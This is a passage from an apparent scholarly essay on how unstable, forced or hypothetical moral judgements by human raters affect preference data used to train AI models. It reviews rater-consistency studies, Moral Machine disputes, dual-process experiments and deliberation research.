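The 14% also matters for every study of deliberation, because these participants switched sides within a week although the researchers gave them no new facts, no arguments and nobody to talk to. If 14% of people switch after a debate, the debate may have done nothing. A study can show that the debate had an effect only if a control group that didn't debate switches less, or in a different direction.

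### Answers without an opinion behind them

People's answers may also change because they had no opinion to begin with. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers months apart were only weakly related. He concluded that many respondents had no view and answered anyway. Such an answer is called a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference*, by contrast, is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. It reflects something the person cares about, but another wording might have brought something else to mind.

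Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. They distinguish four kinds of response and suggest a way to detect each. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. In each example, the same person scored the same reply more than once.

| Kind of response | How to test for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion | Show the same item again later | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
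| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | Reword the item but keep its meaning | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater is confused or not paying attention | Swap the order of the options | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference: the rater holds a real view, perhaps not yet a firm one | Check that answers survive all these changes, fit the rater's related views and predict behaviour | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

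All of these tests check whether each rater is consistent, so they don't detect when two raters consistently interpret the same word differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also sorted the cases by their own judgement, and largely by topic. They counted an erratic score for a greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of any view a person might hold about it. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political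 questions, and none of these was labelled a non-attitude. The study therefore offers little evidence that people have no opinion at all on moral questions.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

One way to remove any ratings that carry no information is to drop the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. They report that dropping the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of the requests.

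In this analysis, "inconsistent" describes how a rater scored different requests on the same theme, because nobody rated the same request twice. Three language models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater who had scored at least five requests in a theme, the researchers calculated how widely those scores varied and divided this by the variation expected in a random set of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scored the requests in a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference.

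The researchers then split the raters at the median for consistency. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. To imitate a small rating project, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the line between harmless and harmful. The label changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half, compared with draws from all raters. It is unclear how these counts yield the 18.6%, and only the 17 changes come from removing inconsistent raters.

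Suppose one rater, Dana, scores every request about self-injury at around 90 and every request about privacy at around 40. Another rater, Eli, scores each request on its details. He gives 10 to someone who asks which household objects to keep away from a relative and 95 to someone who asks for self-injury instructions, and he treats privacy requests the same way. By the researchers' ratio, Dana is highly consistent and Eli is not, so filtering would keep Dana and drop Eli, even though Eli might give exactly the same scores if he did the whole task again.

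This could account for part of the result. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the link between inconsistency and lower harm scores as a sign that noise tends to make ratings more permissive. But people who judge each request on its details may also find more requests harmless, in which case filtering out inconsistent raters removes a point of view along with the noise. The researchers warn that excluding raters may discard valid information, and they leave open whether it produces better reward models. Age, politics, education and other traits were weak predictors of inconsistency, so the filter would probably not remove one social group in particular.

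A filter based on real repetition would avoid Eli's problem but create another. People waver most on close calls, which reveal where someone draws the line between two options. If a developer deletes every unstable answer, the remaining cases are mostly easy ones on which nearly everyone agreed anyway.

### Gross and net change

The effect of these switches on a trained model depends on whether they cancel out. *Gross change* counts everyone who switched, and *net change* is the resulting shift in the group's totals. Ghafouri and colleagues give two examples from PluriHarms, where the same people rated two wordings of the same request. For a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but the group's average moved by only one point. For a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave scores that far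 apart, and the average dropped from 80 to 65.

The same thing can happen with votes. Let p be the share of people whose settled verdict is A, and let e be the chance that anyone's answer on a given day departs from their settled verdict. Then

observed share for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 70% of voters favour an option (p) and each has a 15% chance of giving the opposite answer (e), the option's expected vote share is 0.595 + 0.045, or 64%. The gap between the two options' Bradley-Terry scores falls from 0.85 to 0.58. A second vote a week later would also come out at about 64%, even though about a quarter of the voters (2 × 0.15 × 0.85) would have changed their answer.

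Equal flipping of this kind pulls every result towards 50% but never past it, as long as e is below one half, so a large enough sample will still show the right winner, as Noothigattu and colleagues expected. The effect on a tuned model may be slight. With the weak penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), the ideal odds for A fall from about 4,800:1 to about 315:1, and the model almost never picks B in either case.

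The majority can change if one side's supporters switch answers more often than the other's. Suppose 55% have settled on A, but A's supporters give the other answer 20% of the time and B's supporters only 5% of the time. The observed share for A is then 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.05, or 46%. Fewer answers switch than in the first example (13% compared with 15%), but B now has the majority. With the same weak penalty, a model that should pick A 88% of the time would pick it 18% of the time.

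The kidney and dilemma studies establish gross change, but not which of these two patterns it follows. Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues count departures from each person's own usual answer, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong count reversals in both directions together. In the evenly split kidney pair, A got 52.9% of the choices and instability was 13.6%. If A's and B's supporters flipped equally often, these figures would imply that 54% of participants had settled on A. But the same figures would also appear if only 49% had settled on A, with A's supporters flipping 10% of the time and B's supporters 17%. In a group of 52, the gap between 54% and 49% is two or three people.

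The clearest sign of movement in one direction comes from the reactor request, which the same raters, as a group, judged less harmful in one wording than in the other. However, this evidence depends on a researcher's judgement that the two wordings meant the same thing.

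## Whether hypothetical forced choices show what people hold

A person can answer a forced choice the same way every time even though none of the options expresses her view. Suppose a visitor to the Moral Machine website believes that a driverless car should ignore its victims' sex. The site makes her choose between sparing a man and sparing a woman, and she spares the woman. If she does so every time, her answers are stable, but they suggest that she thinks cars should favour women, a rule she would reject.

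Hypothetical forced-choice questions describe an imagined case, force a choice and reduce the people involved to a few attributes. A decision can have one of these features without the others. A juror, for example, decides a real case after hearing a great deal of detail, but usually still has to choose between guilty and not guilty. Each feature can distort answers in its own way, and deliberation would not correct all these distortions equally.

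### Imagined cases

Researchers cannot put people's lives at risk to stage a sacrificial dilemma, so Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a room with two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the scene and said what they would do.

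Among students who faced real mice, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of those who read the description. Pressing it was the *utilitarian choice*, which harms one mouse to save more, and most students in both groups made it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two options' scores would be about 0.66 for the written answers and 1.66 for the live ones, so a model trained on either set would favour pressing the button.

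The students had also rated ten written sacrificial dilemmas. These ratings predicted what students said they would do about the imagined mice, but did not clearly predict what students did in the room. The lack of a clear link is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about 30 students in the room refused to press, which leaves little variation to predict. Students in the room also made their choice one or two weeks after giving their ratings, whereas the comparison group read about the mice after finishing theirs, apparently in the same sitting. People's ratings of such dilemmas drift within a week, so the delay may explain part of the difference. In the room, the ratings did predict that students more favourable to utilitarian options would press the button sooner, doubt their decision less and feel less uncomfortable.

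Another difficulty is that many students suspected a trick. On average, they said afterwards that they had been 55% sure no shock would come. Bostyn and colleagues found that accounting for this suspicion did not change their results, and most students reported strong discomfort. The room also added a countdown and a watching experimenter, either of which could have affected the choice.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, noted that they had compared imagined and real dilemmas in earlier experiments. In one such experiment, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), people judged whether a player or an audience member in a game show should press a button. When the show was real, more people thought the player should press it. When people only imagined the show, more thought the audience member should. Białek, Turpin and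 Fugelsang (2019) rejected the view that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about moral decisions. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in a reply to their critics, defended the conclusion that people react differently when a dilemma is real.

The gap between hypothetical and real choices was much larger when people could profit from doing harm. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave each of 20 participants £20 and told them that another person was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 on each shock to weaken or stop it. Whatever they kept might be multiplied, up to £200. They met the other person, felt a mild sample shock and watched what they took to be live video of the person's hand. On average, they kept £12.52. A separate group of 26 read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep £1.53 on average. Of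 88 other people asked to predict the result, 74% expected participants to keep less money in the real version than in the hypothetical one.

Part of this gap probably comes from the form of the question. Participants in the real version made 20 small decisions and could compromise on each. Readers of the short description said only whether they would spend the £20 to protect the other person or keep it. Only 7% of the 26 readers, or two people, said they would keep anything. If both kept the full £20, the average would be almost exactly the one reported. The researchers had also recruited the real group for a study of economic decisions, while the readers imagined a psychology experiment. The researchers acknowledged this difference but thought the gap was too large for it to explain.

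FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imagined version more detailed in stages. People kept more money when the description was fuller, and more again when they worked through all 20 decisions on a computer. In the last version, 15 people met the other person and felt the sample shock, but the money and the later shocks remained imaginary. They kept about as much as the people deciding with real money. The groups were small, but the results suggest that sparse descriptions cause much of the gap between imagined and real choices, and that people can answer realistically about an imagined case if they know enough about it.

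The real choices were not necessarily the better moral judgements, because the people who kept the money stood to gain, which Rawls gave as a reason for disregarding a verdict. Some of them may have thought they were doing wrong. A developer who wants a model to learn what people think is right therefore has good reason to prefer the written answers here. Participants in the mouse experiment faced no such temptation, so its gap, though smaller, is more worrying for anyone who relies on imagined cases.

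### Forced answers

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can decline to rank the victims of a crash. They asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, in samples roughly matched to the two populations, how driverless cars should be programmed. Half of the possible topics were personal traits such as age, sex and fitness, and others concerned the situation, such as how many people would die. Some respondents, chosen at random, had to favour one group over the other, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

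When people had to choose whether a self-driving car should save men or women, 87.7% chose women. Those answers would give a reward model a score gap of almost 2 in favour of women. But when equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. The forced answers may still be sincere, because someone can lean towards saving women if she must pick and also object to a car that follows this rule.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and other members of the Moral Machine team objected to the wording of the options. The two unequal options mentioned killing, but the option to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" did not. It would have sounded less attractive as an instruction to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, their equal-treatment option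 was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for it was still 92.6% on the question about sex and 84.7% on the question about social status. But Awad and colleagues noted that support for equal treatment had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. On the question about whether pedestrians were obeying the law, 53.1% now preferred to save the law-abiding.

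The Moral Machine's defenders also argued that visitors could express indifference to age by ignoring it, since every dilemma varied at least one other feature. If millions had done this, age would have had no effect on the results. That argument holds for the combined results, but it requires each visitor to notice the option and ignore age consistently across 13 dilemmas. Awad and colleagues conceded that no visitor could state this indifference directly.

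Awad and colleagues' best evidence came from an unpublished part of the site. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning that the feature should not count. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most people favoured the young. This contradicts Bigman and Gray's finding that about 80% of respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier forced choices, which may have biased the final settings towards those choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among people who had moved the slider in question, but the starting position could still have influenced where those people stopped.

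The two teams agree about sex, fitness and status, but their dispute over age is unresolved. On status, visitors' answers on the sliders contradicted choices made in the site's dilemmas, where visitors tended to save high-status characters. Awad and colleagues thought the dilemma choices might reflect an implicit bias that visitors would not want a car to act on.

Kidney studies have offered another way to avoid choosing between patients, which is to flip a coin. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, used this option. People used it across most pairs of patients. The models rarely used it, and they rarely chose the statements that researchers tried in its place, such as "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney".

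The researchers then trained four smaller models on the choices of 132 people, using 30 of the 40 pairs each person had judged. Before training, none of the models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. The models also did not choose the coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because people differ in which choices they find hard, and the models saw only the two patients and not who was judging them. But a model trained only on forced choices has no examples of indecision to learn from.

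A coin option is also ambiguous. Ben, in the earlier example, favoured a coin toss after a week of thought. Someone else might choose the coin because she cannot make up her mind. Their answers would be recorded identically, though only Ben's is a considered judgement. Separate options for "their claims are equal" and "I can't decide" would distinguish the two.

### Cases reduced to a few attributes

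In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should get a kidney. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and judged three pairs of patients, explaining their reasons as they went. Each profile listed six facts, such as the years of life the patient would gain and the number of dependents.

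Half the participants used thresholds or similar rules that a simple scoring model misses. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, because they had learned that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. If someone gives a patient one point for having any dependents, the first dependent adds a point and the second adds nothing. A linear model adds up a fixed weight for each unit of each attribute, so both dependents must add the same amount. If each adds half a point, the model underestimates the first and overestimates the second.

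A more flexible model could learn this rule from enough answers, but it could not recover facts that the participants had supplied themselves. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had a dependent, while patient B would gain 20 and had none. One participant chose A, imagining that 10 more years would let a child reach adulthood before losing a parent. The profile didn't give the dependent's age. If the dependent had been 17, this reason would not have applied, but the data would show only a vote for A. The participant added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," which a pairwise choice doesn't record either.

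Some participants also weighed whether it was fair to use an attribute. They thought obesity might affect the outcome of a transplant but hesitated to count it against patients who could not control it. Six of the 20 expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said further information might change them. While explaining their judgements, four changed their minds about which attributes mattered. One first dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided it was a sign of quality of life.

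People's explanations are an imperfect record of how they decide, as Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding suggests, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledged that participants may have been influenced by things they didn't mention. Twenty interviews are also too few to estimate reliably how common each way of thinking is. But they do show that two people can cast the same vote for reasons that would lead them to vote differently in the next case. The researchers suggested adding short discussions to surveys, and using citizens' assemblies when a community needs a single policy.

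### The case for asking such questions

Real cases are hard to use in research because many factors vary at once. If a hospital committee chooses a younger patient who is also healthier and has waited longer, nobody can tell from the decision how much age mattered. An invented pair of patients can differ only in age. Imagined cases also let researchers ask about decisions that nobody has yet had to make. Awad and colleagues used them for this reason to study driverless cars before the cars reached the market.

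Short online questions reach far more people than an experiment with cages and a shock machine. The Moral Machine's visitors were self-selected, but Bigman and Gray's forced condition closely reproduced the site's results in samples much closer to the general population. The preference for saving women was therefore not peculiar to the site's visitors, even if the forced-choice format largely produced it.

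The strongest defence of hypothetical forced choices is that they are meant to find out what people think is right, so a failure to predict behaviour is no objection. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, gave 240 people 24 dilemmas and asked them either whether an act was acceptable or whether they would do it. Their closeness to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they called acceptable. A woman may think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, and still be unable to do it if that person is her brother. An AI system has no family ties, so her view of what is acceptable seems a better guide for it than what she would do.

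This defence works well for imagined cases but badly for forced answers, because someone who holds the principle that sex should not count cannot express it when the only options are a man and a woman.

### What deliberation could correct

If people answered the same question again after deliberating, their answers about imagined cases would probably be closer to the ones they would give in real cases. A briefing or a conversation with a transplant patient can supply much of the detail that a one-line description lacks, and added detail brought the answers about imagined shocks closer to those about real ones. Participants would still have nothing at stake. That may be an advantage where self-interest would sway them, but it is unclear whether they would stand by their verdict if someone actually had to suffer for it.

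If discussion convinced everyone that two patients had equal claims, a forced choice would still make each person name one of them, and the tally might hardly change. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that deliberation had changed nothing. Adding separate options for equal treatment and indecision fixes this, takes less effort than a weekend of discussion, and also works for single-round votes.

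Deliberation would only partly solve the problem of reduced options. Participants could ask how old the dependent is, or agree on when waiting time should start to count. But if they then had to mark A or B on the original form, a model trained on the forms would learn none of these details. The group would also have to record its reasons and conditions, for example in a written recommendation.

Comparisons between surveys and deliberating groups can easily confuse the effect of deliberation with the effect of the options offered. If survey respondents must choose between two patients while an assembly may recommend a lottery, the assembly's different answer could come from its discussions or from the extra option. To separate the two, researchers need to offer both groups the same options.

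## What further thinking does to one person's verdict

The cheapest way to get more considered answers from raters would be to slow them down or show them arguments for both options before they choose, since neither requires organising a discussion. Whether this private deliberation is worth paying for depends on how often it changes a verdict, and in which direction.

Psychologists have studied this mostly with sacrificial dilemmas, because an influential theory predicts how more thinking should change people's answers. The psychologist Joshua Greene's *dual-process hypothesis* is that people judge these cases in two ways. A fast, automatic and often emotional response favours following rules against harming others. A slower, more effortful process weighs the outcomes and favours the utilitarian choice.

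The hypothesis would explain why people treat two similar cases differently. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the stranger. Greene proposes that pushing the stranger sets off a strong automatic objection, which slow thinking seldom overrides, while diverting the trolley sets off a weak one or none.

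If this is right, people should make more utilitarian choices when they think for longer and fewer when they can't think properly. Quick votes would then tend to favour rules against harm, and averaging them would not remove that tendency.

### Less time, or something else to think about

Researchers can test the prediction by setting a deadline or by adding *mental load*, a second task that uses up attention while people judge the dilemma.

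Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested how mental load affects moral judgement in an experiment with 82 people. Participants read dilemmas on a screen while digits scrolled past underneath. Under load, they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of Greene's theory, says the team predicted that load would make utilitarian answers slower, rarer or both. Load made utilitarian answers about 0.75 seconds slower and did not change the speed of other answers, as Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) recount in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*. However, it did not make utilitarian answers rarer. The experiment therefore gave some support to Greene's theory but did not show that thinking changes anyone's verdict.

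Suter and Hertwig (2011) did find a change in verdicts. In one experiment, they set a deadline for some of the 67 participants. In a second, they told some of the 80 participants to answer quickly and others to deliberate. The hurried participants gave fewer utilitarian answers in contested cases of direct physical harm, such as the footbridge case. Hurrying made no difference in less personal cases.

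Tinghög and colleagues tested Greene's prediction that people give more utilitarian answers when they have time to think. They gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%, a difference that was in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction and small enough to be chance. In the footbridge case, where the theory predicts a strong effect, 25% of the hurried group approved of pushing, compared with 15% of the delayed group. In a separate experiment, 311 students gave utilitarian answers 46.0% of the time under mental load and 50.7% without it. That difference was in the direction Greene predicted, but it too could have been chance.

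Thirty-five seconds may be long enough to think about a short dilemma. The researchers checked that deadlines make people rely on intuition, but they used a different task with a seven-second limit, so the check doesn't establish that the 35-second deadline prevented reflection.

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 experiments with 14,003 participants in total. Some used deadlines or mental load, some instructed people to think carefully, and others tired or stressed them beforehand. On average, people who were able or encouraged to think more were more utilitarian by 0.06 standard deviations, a small difference that was not quite statistically significant. If half of the people who think less favour the utilitarian option, an effect of this size means that about 52% of those who think more would favour it. At the top of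 the 95% confidence interval, 0.12, the share would be about 55%.

Even 0.06 may be too high. Rehren found few small published experiments with results against the theory, which suggests that some such results were never published. One standard correction for this lowered the average to −0.02.

A defender of Greene's theory could reply that many of the methods failed to change how much people thought. Experiments in which a check confirmed that the method had worked showed a slightly larger average effect, 0.11, which was statistically significant. Rehren answers that if the methods failed, the experiments do not support the theory either. That is a good answer to a defender of the theory, but it leaves open how more effective encouragement to think would affect people's judgements.

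Haste has clearer effects in some other moral tasks. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024) describes experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or exploit the other. Players could then punish their partners. Under time pressure, cooperative players punished exploiters less often, and punishment of cooperative partners increased. Hurried players were also more inclined to punish regardless of how the game had gone. So the lack of an average effect in trolley cases does not mean that hasty answers are safe on every moral subject.

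### Two answers from the same person

Experiments that compare a hurried group with an unhurried one measure only net change, so they miss people whose switches cancel out.

The *two-response method* follows individuals instead. Participants first give the answer that comes to mind, under a strict deadline and while memorising a visual pattern. They then see the dilemma again and give a final answer with no time limit. Bago and De Neys (2018) used this method in *The intuitive greater good*. In a later commentary, *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) reports that the vast majority of participants whose final answer was utilitarian had also given that answer first, so they did not need slow thinking to overrule an initial objection.

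This result covers only people who ended up choosing the utilitarian option. Suppose 60 out of 100 people did, and 54 of them had chosen it at first. Then six people switched to it, but any number of the other 40 could have started with it and switched away. A later two-response study by Vega and colleagues looked at revision more generally and found that few people changed their answers. How right the first answer felt helped predict who would change it and how long they would rethink it. Extreme judgements, on either side, came faster and felt more right than moderate ones.

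People thus seem to change their verdicts most often when they were unsure to begin with, as in the repeated kidney choices. But the method may underestimate how often reflection changes minds, because people who have just given an answer may want to look consistent, and the second round gives them no new facts or arguments.

When people do change their verdicts, they don't reliably change them in the direction Greene's theory predicts. In Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura's *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (2022), the share of 119 Japanese students who would divert the trolley fell from 52.9% to 43.7% after they thought about it alone.

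*An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* (2013) looked for changes of mind within a single decision by tracking people's mouse cursors. If people first favour the rule and then decide against it, the cursor should head towards one answer and then swerve to the other. Two studies did not find the predicted reversals.

Greene has since accepted that neither kind of answer is reliably faster. He still argues that different mental processes produce them, partly because patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion make far more utilitarian judgements. Patil and colleagues (2021) also support his view, finding that people who are more able and inclined to reason tend to give more utilitarian answers. But these people may differ from others in many ways, such as education, so it doesn't follow that a person would become more utilitarian if a developer made her think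 for longer.

A shift towards utilitarian answers also would not prove that people's judgements had improved. De Neys traces the temptation to think otherwise to puzzles in which slow thinking corrects a mistake that anyone can check. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Ten cents quickly comes to mind as the price of the ball, but a moment's calculation gives five. Moral dilemmas have no such agreed answer, and slow thinking can go wrong even in arithmetic. In one experiment that De Neys cites, people had to say whether sums such as (32 − 8) / 4 leave a remainder. Some could be answered correctly with a shortcut, which was to assume that if all the numbers are even, there is probably no remainder. On these, people with lower cognitive capacity did better than those with higher capacity, who tended to work through each step and risked slips.

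### Reading reasons for the other side

A considered judgement also requires opposing reasons, which none of these experiments supplied. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested the effects of thinking and of arguments separately in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*.

In one experiment, some participants solved puzzles like the bat and ball before judging dilemmas, to put them in a reflective frame of mind. They gave more utilitarian answers than the control group. According to Rehren, the original samples had 92 and 72 people. A replication project led by the philosopher Florian Cova repeated the experiment with 298 people and did not find the effect.

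The second experiment used Haidt's story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together. Each participant read either a strong or a weak argument that the pair had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which contraception rules out here. The weak one was that more lovemaking means more love in the world. Neither argument swayed participants who answered at once. Those who had to reflect for two minutes first were more accepting after the strong argument than after the weak one.

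If this is right, more time helps when people have a good argument to consider. It would also be evidence against the view that people only look for reasons to support a verdict they have already reached. However, the finding comes from one story, and a more lenient rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone reversed their verdict. Cova's project did not repeat this part.

In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) directly measured how often people reverse their decisions. Participants chose between two options in a dilemma. They then read reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. Opposing reasons produced more changes than supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small, and most people in every group kept their first decision.

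Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than those against it. Stanley and colleagues saw this as a sign of motivated thinking. That may be partly right, but people who chose an option because they found the case for it stronger would give the same ratings without any bias. Participants may also have learned little from the reasons because they already knew them, for example that pushing one man would save five.

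Reasons that people think up themselves may strengthen their attachment to rules, according to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023). This is close to the opposite of what Greene's theory would suggest. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, so a particular kind of reason could be responsible (PsyPost's summary, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*).

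### A class on eating meat

Most of these experiments gave people a few minutes with an invented case. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, studied longer deliberation and a choice students make every day, whether to eat meat. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article, attended a 50-minute discussion class and had the option of watching a related video.

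In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. Since the researchers assigned the topics, the class probably caused most of this difference. The difference implies that at least about 14% of the respondents in the meat group held a different view than they otherwise would have.

Students might answer a questionnaire the way they think their teachers want, so the researchers also collected 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards in the meat group, and stayed at 52% in the control group. Konya and colleagues count judgements as considered when they determine what people do. By that standard, some of these students had acquired a new considered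 judgement.

Because the students also discussed the issue in class, their deliberation was not purely private, and the researchers could not tell whether the article, the video or the discussion changed their opinions. The set article also argued for vegetarianism. A class that defended meat-eating might have moved opinion the other way, or not at all. The study shows that instruction can change moral opinions, but not what students would have concluded after hearing an equally good case for each side. For developers, whoever selects the arguments may influence the verdicts more than the extra thinking time does.

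### Biases that survive training

Deliberation might still be valuable if it seldom changed verdicts but removed known biases from them. Professional philosophers should be a good group to check for this, since many have spent years thinking about the same cases that psychologists use.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers on trolley cases and on a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save exactly 200, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When Tversky and Kahneman used this wording, 72% of people chose the first programme. When they said instead that 400 people would die under that programme, which means the same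 thing, only 22% chose it.

The philosophers were as susceptible to the wording as other academics were, and the order in which they read the trolley cases also affected their verdicts. Experts on these issues and philosophers who said they had already held a stable opinion did no better. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This reduced neither bias and barely changed the verdicts, apart from slightly lowering support for pushing the man off the footbridge.

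A short enforced pause is a mild test of reflection, and philosophers may do better on cases they are working on than in an online survey. But if deliberation means only expertise and a little more time, the result still undermines the third claim, that deliberation produces considered verdicts. Someone can know the arguments, pause to think and still answer differently depending on whether the question mentions 200 survivors or 400 deaths.

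Developers can vary the wording between raters so that no single version decides the result. With Tversky and Kahneman's figures, an even mix would put support for the certain option at 47%. A reward model would learn that people are almost evenly divided, although most favoured the option under one description and opposed it under the other. Showing each rater both descriptions would at least let her notice that they describe the same options and decide which answer she stands by.

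## What small-group discussion does to moral verdicts

Discussion brings up objections that a person thinking alone might miss, but it also gives people reasons to agree that have nothing to do with the case, such as politeness or wanting to finish. To separate these effects, researchers need each person's private verdict before the discussion, the verdict the group agrees on, and each person's private verdict afterwards.

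Suppose Grace, Hugo and Iris rate whether it was acceptable to tell a lie that raised money for people in need, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). Alone, they give 6, 4 and 2, an average of 4. They then have three minutes to agree on one number. Grace argues hardest, the other two don't want to hold everyone up, and they settle on 5. Asked again in private, they all give their original ratings. The group's verdict is a point above the members' average, but nobody has changed their mind. The verdict would also have been 5 if all three had changed their minds and privately given 5 afterwards.

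A group verdict on a yes-or-no question can also hide disagreement. If two people in a group of three favour an option and the third gives way, a developer who enters the group's verdict once for each member records a 2–1 split as 3–0.

### Groups that became more utilitarian

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) took all three measurements in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*. Keshmirian's dissertation, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes both of their experiments in detail. In the first experiment, 73 people in Munich, in 16 groups of four or five, judged 16 scenarios in which a character breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit. Some were sacrificial dilemmas and others were closer to ordinary life. In one example, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because exposing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs.

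Participants first rated 16 scenarios privately. Each group then discussed eight of them for three minutes apiece and agreed on a rating for each, after which everyone rated all 16 again alone. The groups' ratings were slightly more utilitarian than their members' first ratings, averaging 4.25 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.99. But the later private ratings returned to their initial level, and they did not differ between the discussed scenarios and the undiscussed ones, which served as a control.

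An average can stay the same even when individuals change their ratings, if the changes cancel out. The researchers partly addressed this by checking whether members' later ratings followed their own group's earlier majority, and found no sign of it. The researchers concluded that people had consented to group verdicts they did not personally accept.

The second experiment, with 70 people in 15 groups on video calls, is less clear. The average rating rose from 3.87 in private to 4.11 in groups, then fell to 4.01 in private. Keshmirian and her co-authors read this as the same temporary shift. However, the last figure was not reliably different from either of the others, and taken at face value it means that more than half of the shift survived. Groups discussed all eight scenarios this time, so there were no undiscussed ones for comparison. The researchers had also chosen the scenarios by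 the size of their effects in the first experiment, which made another rise in the group verdicts more likely. (In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested groups of language models for the same shift.)

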